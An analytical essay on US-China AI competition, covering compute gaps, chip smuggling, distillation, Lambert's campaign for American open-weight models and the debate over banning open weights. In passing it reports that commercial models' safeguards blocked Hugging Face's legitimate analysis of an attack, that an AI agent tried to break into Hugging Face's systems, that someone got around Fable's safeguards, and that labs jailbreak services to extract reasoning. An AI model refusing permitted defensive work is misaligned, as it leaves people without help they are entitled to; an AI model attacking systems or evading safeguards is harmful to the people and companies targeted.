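Chinese companies have far less compute than a gap of a few months might suggest. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that the total compute installed in the United States in 2027 will be six or seven times larger than the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. That projection assumes the US does not enforce its controls more strictly.

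On most measures, Chinese labs catch up faster than a rough calculation would predict. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a quarter each year, or to a tenth according to Amodei. At those rates, a lab with one-sixth of a rival's compute would need 9 to 16 months to match the rival's current model. However, the calculation treats each country as a single lab. US compute also serves far more users and is divided among several competing companies, so individual labs may differ less in training compute.

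Chinese labs may also have more chips than the rules allow. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips. The paper's public evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China.

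Most of that discrepancy has an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. The discrepancy also includes ordinary servers. The prices are more suspicious. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, the price of a server full of AI chips. The authors count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight GPUs, that would be about 220,000 chips. The rest of their estimate must come from earlier years or from private data that outsiders cannot check.

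Skill explains some of the rest, since more compute does not guarantee a better model. Lambert agreed with Patel, who said on a podcast in November 2026 that Moonshot's researchers are probably as good as those at American labs and that the company lacks only compute and the means to deploy its models. Patel added that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all at times fallen behind Chinese labs while spending more.

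Some critics of the controls argue that scarcity made Chinese labs efficient. DeepSeek's communication software is evidence for this, because its engineers wrote it to cope with the H800's slow links. But a mixture-of-experts design saves money for any lab, and Patel and colleagues note that leading American labs had used 8-bit training for some time. They also expected Western labs, which have more chips, to copy DeepSeek's improvements almost immediately. Lambert was sure that DeepSeek would have used more GPUs at once if it could. He also understood why a Chinese company would boast of doing more with less, and said he would probably do the same in its position.

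Huang makes the other part of this objection, that controls speed up China's own chip production. Rhodium Group projects that if the US let Chinese firms rent American compute through US cloud companies, its lead in 2030 would be fivefold with slow growth in Chinese chipmaking and threefold with fast growth. Under strict controls, its lead would be seventeenfold with slow growth and fivefold with fast growth. Strict controls would therefore gain the US nothing by 2030 if they turned slow growth into fast growth. They would still give it a twelvefold lead in 2027, which matters most to people who, like Amodei, expect very powerful AI soon.

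### Distillation

Chinese labs may also keep up by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. A lab might send a strong model thousands of programming problems, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the work of finding good answers by trial and error. DeepSeek showed how effective distillation can be when it used 800,000 examples, produced with a reasoning model, to teach smaller models to reason.

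American companies allege that Chinese labs distill their models on a large scale. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, whose terms forbid using their outputs to build competitors. Lambert thought this was hard to prove because so much ChatGPT text was already on the web. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of "distillation attacks". The White House issued a memorandum on the subject in April (Sokhansanj 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*), and Anthropic raised it again in a policy paper during President Trump's visit to China in May.

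In his Interconnects reply, *The distillation panic*, Lambert accepts that some Chinese labs break into or trick American services to get more than the companies mean to reveal, especially the models' reasoning steps, which are very useful for training. He wants this stopped, but says it should be called "jailbreaking or abuse". Distillation itself is a standard technique. Ai2 trained its Olmo models partly on the outputs of other companies' models, and Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese ones. Elon Musk conceded in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

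Lambert told Shao that the biggest unknown was how much the Chinese labs hack these services and how much they pay for them like other customers. Anthropic's published evidence did not convince him that theft was happening on a massive scale. His *How distillation is used today* adds that open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a lab can distil without Claude or GPT.

Distillation more easily explains why a lab stays a few months behind than why it leads, because the stronger model has to exist first. But other things produce the same delay, such as later access to training data. Shao said a researcher in Beijing had told her that American labs pay tens of millions of dollars for exclusive use of some data, and that Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. Better defences against distillation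 might help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic published new ones in October 2026 and OpenAI in November. If the defences work, and Chinese labs depend heavily on American models, the next Chinese models should be further behind.

Lambert worries more about how the US government will respond. When he wrote *The distillation panic*, a bill had passed a committee in Congress, an executive order called for action, and members of Congress were scrutinising American companies that build on Chinese models. He feared that broad rules would make Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use in the US, which would hurt American academics and small companies most. He thought replacements would take at least six months to build, by which time many researchers would have moved to closed systems or other subjects. He expected that Chinese labs would probably carry on regardless.

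He also cites Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about technology, who thinks that distillation may hold labs back because those that depend on it never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off would help the US at first but could make them stronger competitors later. Lambert notes that people make the same argument about chips. He concludes only that the US should not crack down on all distillation, not that it should let the abuse continue.

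## American leadership in open models as a strategic concern

Lambert argues that the United States should respond to China's open-weight models mainly by building better ones. He began campaigning for this in July 2025 with *The American DeepSeek Project*, published on Interconnects. A month later he expanded the idea into the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models).

Lambert's argument starts from how people use open models. Researchers who want a model they can inspect and retrain usually choose the best one they can download, as do companies that want to adapt a model to their own data. By mid-2025 the best downloadable models were Chinese. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the campaign's founding essay, gives the example of training models on problems whose answers software can check, the method behind recent reasoning models. Most published research on this method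 had used Alibaba's Qwen models. Lambert expects the next breakthrough to come from whichever models researchers use. His benchmark for a breakthrough is the Transformer, the design that Google invented and shared and that all leading language models now use.

He also worried about trust, because nobody can prove that a Chinese model will never leave vulnerabilities in the code it writes, though he thought this very unlikely in the near future. Chinese companies would also engage less fully with American courts. He expected the chip controls to push Chinese models towards a rival software ecosystem, at the expense of American companies.

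The point about research is the weaker part of this argument, because academics publish what they learn from Qwen and American labs can use it too. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert gives an example of how fast ideas spread. Gated Delta Networks, a design for handling long texts with less computation, appeared in late 2024. By mid-2026, related designs were in Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's latest Qwen models and Ai2's Olmo Hybrid.

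Dependence is a more serious concern. A company can keep a downloaded model forever, but it has usually built its product expecting a better version to follow. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, that product would fall behind. This does not look imminent, since Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in July 2026, but whether to continue is China's decision.

### What Lambert asked for

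Lambert's first goal was a fully open model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 by mid-2027, with the capabilities of the best public models of 2025. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million over two years, mostly for compute.

The ATOM essay's main recommendation is at least one American lab devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading GPUs. Further down, it calls for several clusters of that size, so that the labs can learn from one another and the effort can survive one failure. It argues against spreading the money over many small projects, because none would have enough compute to build a leading model.

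At $2 an hour per H100, one such cluster costs $175 million a year, or $350 million over two years. That fits Lambert's estimate if salaries are modest. Three clusters would cost about $1 billion, so the $100 million figure is for a much smaller effort than the essay proposes.

Money may not be the main obstacle either. When the host of a November 2026 podcast asked why nobody had spent a few billion dollars on an open model better than Kimi, Patel blamed a shortage of talent, with most of the best researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and the rest scattered across start-ups. Lambert quoted this in an essay carried by radio.dk and said he agreed completely. He had written in 2025 that America already had the talent, compute and capital and only needed to put them in the right place.

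The campaign could also weaken the American companies that lead in closed models. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, argues that strong open models slow AI development because they cut the profits that closed labs reinvest. Lambert agrees about the effect but welcomes it, since it would give society more time to adapt and leave less power with a few companies. He still wants American companies to make the best models. The two aims partly conflict, because by his account the closed labs' revenue pays for their lead.

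### Who uses Chinese open models

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) measured how far Chinese models had spread. Florian Brand works at the AI company Prime Intellect and helps Lambert track open models for Interconnects. The two followed about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and assigned each to a region by its developer's headquarters. Their main measure is downloads from Hugging Face, which include any request for a model's files, even from an automated program.

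China overtook the United States in total downloads in late July 2025. The table shows cumulative downloads since November 2023.

| Developer's region | By March 2025 | By March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Chinese models also gained on other measures. Developers who publish an adapted model usually name the original, and Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new adaptations in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of the tokens that open models processed rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

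The Chinese lead in downloads comes mostly from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million. All the other Chinese developers together account for about 210 million, far fewer than the American total. About three-quarters of all downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. A large American model of the kind Lambert first proposed would therefore do little to close the gap. But the ATOM essay also calls for a family of smaller models, and Lambert has been pressing Nvidia to release some.

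Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of people, while a software test may fetch the same small model thousands of times. Many Chinese users download models from other sites, such as ModelScope. OpenRouter's figures cover actual use, but only on one service and only for the ten most-used open models each month. The two measures can differ widely for a single developer. Xiaomi had 27% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in January 2026 without a comparable number of downloads.

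Lambert and Brand changed their method in July 2025. Before then, they used Hugging Face data on six large developers and removed unusual spikes. Afterward, they collected the figures themselves for every developer and left the spikes in. This change may account for some of the later growth, but it is unlikely to explain the whole Chinese lead, because the adaptations and the OpenRouter data show the same shift.

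To compare new models fairly, the two devised a Relative Adoption Metric:

downloads of the model after a given number of days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

A four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, for example, scored 4.8 because it had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, while the tenth-ranked model in its class had 500,000 at the same age. OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model scored 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1. So developers adopt American models quickly when good ones appear, although GPT-OSS had little competition in its size class. It had 38 million total downloads, and the runner-up had 6 million.

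### American open models in late 2026

Some of the demand for American models comes from companies that will not use Chinese ones. Lambert wrote in May 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek. The ATOM essay mentions fears of backdoors, insecure code and censored answers. A company can keep its data from the developer by running the model on its own computers, but that does not settle these fears. This reluctance supports Lambert's claim that American open models would find customers. It also limits the dependence on Chinese models that he warns about.

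By summer 2026 Lambert saw several American teams making progress. In *Open models recap*, a July podcast, he and Brand discussed Nvidia, Arcee, Poolside and Thinking Machines, a start-up that had just released its first model, Inkling. None was yet close to the best Chinese labs, and they said American developers were learning how hard those labs' models were to match. They guessed that an American company would join the leading group of open-model developers by late November, and named Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI as the most likely candidates.

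The guess was nearly right, but the company was Amazon, which released its Ergo model on 1 December. Lambert said the next day that Ergo scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That put it six months behind the best closed models. American open-weight models had usually been eight or nine months behind, and the best Chinese ones four to six. Lambert said he was cautiously very optimistic.

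Ergo is not the fully open model he had campaigned for. Amazon attached an acceptable use policy and a licence that requires some users to share revenue. Brand called the spread of such licences "two steps backwards", because developers had adopted simpler terms after DeepSeek-R1. A restrictive licence had already put Meta's Llama at a disadvantage to Qwen, which came with fewer conditions.

It is also unclear who will keep paying for American open models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to pay, because a market with many model developers makes it less dependent on a few giant customers who may design their own chips. But Lambert saw its spending as Jensen Huang's personal bet and thought much of it would probably end after he resigned in November. Lambert expects a group of companies to eventually fund a shared set of open models, as he wrote in an essay listed by Play Podcasts, but he could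 not say when.

### Restrictions on the models themselves

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models as well as chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Fable was available again by mid-July.

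The order was enforceable because Anthropic runs the models on its own servers. A government cannot switch off an open-weight model in the same way, since anyone who has downloaded it can keep using and copying it. To restrict open models, a government would have to stop developers from publishing weights or companies from using them.

Two days after the order, Lambert (2026) accepted in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* that officials had a legitimate but narrow security concern, because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. But he thought the response was excessive, and argued that any ban on exporting model weights would do the United States lasting harm. He also argued that American labs could not function if their foreign staff were barred from working with the best models. He told open-source supporters to stop celebrating Anthropic's trouble, because he thought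 similar action against an open model was very likely.

In July, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that within six months the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model well above the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. He expected the first such model to be Chinese. Four days later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July.

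The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Officials had earlier discussed putting several labs on the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. They had also discussed making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. On 24 July dozens of companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposed restrictions.

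There was no ban by early December, a month after Moonshot made its even stronger K3.1 Pro free to download. Lambert's six-month window runs until mid-January. He still thought one cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model could be enough to trigger a ban.

### The case against a ban

Lambert's best argument against a ban is that criminals and foreign governments could still download the model elsewhere, while American companies would lose a tool for defending themselves. Brand described a July case in which Hugging Face was investigating an AI agent's attempt to break into its systems. The safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked the company's analysis of the attack, so it used the less capable GLM instead.

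In June, Lambert and Xu made a broader case to general readers in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. They argue that open software has supported education, competition and innovation for decades, and that many American start-ups cannot afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices. They add that if the US restricted open models because of China, other countries would adopt Chinese ones. Just Security published a similar warning about closing down American open-weight development, arguing that doing so would probably not slow China.

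The op-ed is less convincing on security. It relies on the old rule that enough people reading a program will find its bugs, but nobody can read billions of parameters the way people read source code. It also claims that engineers can train out unwanted behaviour such as censorship. A year earlier, Lambert wrote that fine-tuning alone could not fix many of the problems with Chinese models, citing Perplexity's altered version of DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

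Amodei opposes a ban too. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that the company had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, since the worst model might be one that a lab trains in secret for the Chinese army. His first priority is therefore for the US to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wants action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

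Two weeks earlier, Lambert had accused Anthropic of effectively asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models through its campaign against distillation. Amodei rules out a blanket ban in his statement, but sanctions on the labs that distil could have much the same effect on American users. Lambert and Amodei still disagree, mostly about those measures.

### Open weights and the chip controls

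Restricting China's access to chips is in tension with giving away models trained on American chips. If an American lab publishes a model's weights, a Chinese lab gets the result of the training without needing the chips. The GPU time for Meta's largest Llama 3 model would cost about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour, yet anyone can start from the finished weights. A fully open release gives away more, because the data and code show how to build the next model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule left this gap open, since it covered certain closed weights but exempted published ones.

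Neither the ATOM essay nor the op-ed addresses this objection. It is weak for now, because the best Chinese open models are ahead of the American ones and Chinese labs have little to gain from weaker weights. Meeting Lambert's original target would not have helped those labs much either, since a model with 2025's capabilities would be old by 2027. But the ATOM essay calls for the best open models in the world, and the campaign would help Chinese labs more as it got closer to that goal.

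Publishing the weights of powerful American models works directly against export controls if the aim is to stop China from training such models, as Amodei wants. It does less damage if the controls mainly limit how many people China can serve, as Lambert expected in 2025, because a Chinese company would still need chips to run the American models. However, an efficient American design would let that company serve more users with the chips it has.

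### Dangerous abilities

The other serious objection is that open weights give everyone access to dangerous abilities. Developers of closed models can monitor users, refuse requests and withdraw a model. Amodei points out that safeguards on open weights are very hard to maintain and that nobody can recall a published model.

Lambert accepts that the risk will grow. He thinks the safest arrangement is for closed models to reach each new level of capability first, with open ones several months behind, so that companies and governments have time to prepare. He thinks a model should not be open-weight if it is as far ahead of its rivals as Claude Mythos was when Anthropic announced it. This is hard to reconcile with a campaign for American leadership in open models, unless leadership means beating other open models, not closed ones. He also argues that closed services are less secure than their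 owners suggest, since outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos during its limited trial.

In July, Lambert claimed that publishing Mythos's weights by then would have done relatively little harm. In October, he compared this claim with what had happened since, in another essay on radio.dk. In his judgment, GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level in cybersecurity, and more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence of a disaster. But there was also a wave of critical software vulnerabilities that month, and Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for what was coming.

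A quiet month is weak evidence, as Lambert partly concedes. He thinks hostile governments have probably used such models to steal information without the public knowing. He guesses that closed models are finding most of the new vulnerabilities, but says he is very unsure.

Lambert's replies also deal almost entirely with hacking, where companies can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Amodei worries more about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Lambert's argument that wide access helps defenders keep up does not address this risk.

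Amodei and Lambert both want better independent testing of models. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that they should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. A rule against releasing models that fail safety tests amounts to a ban on those models, and a purely American rule would not stop a Chinese lab from releasing one. Amodei therefore says that testing has to be global, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Lambert agrees that only a global agreement could limit what open models can do, but wrote in July that the world was not close to one.
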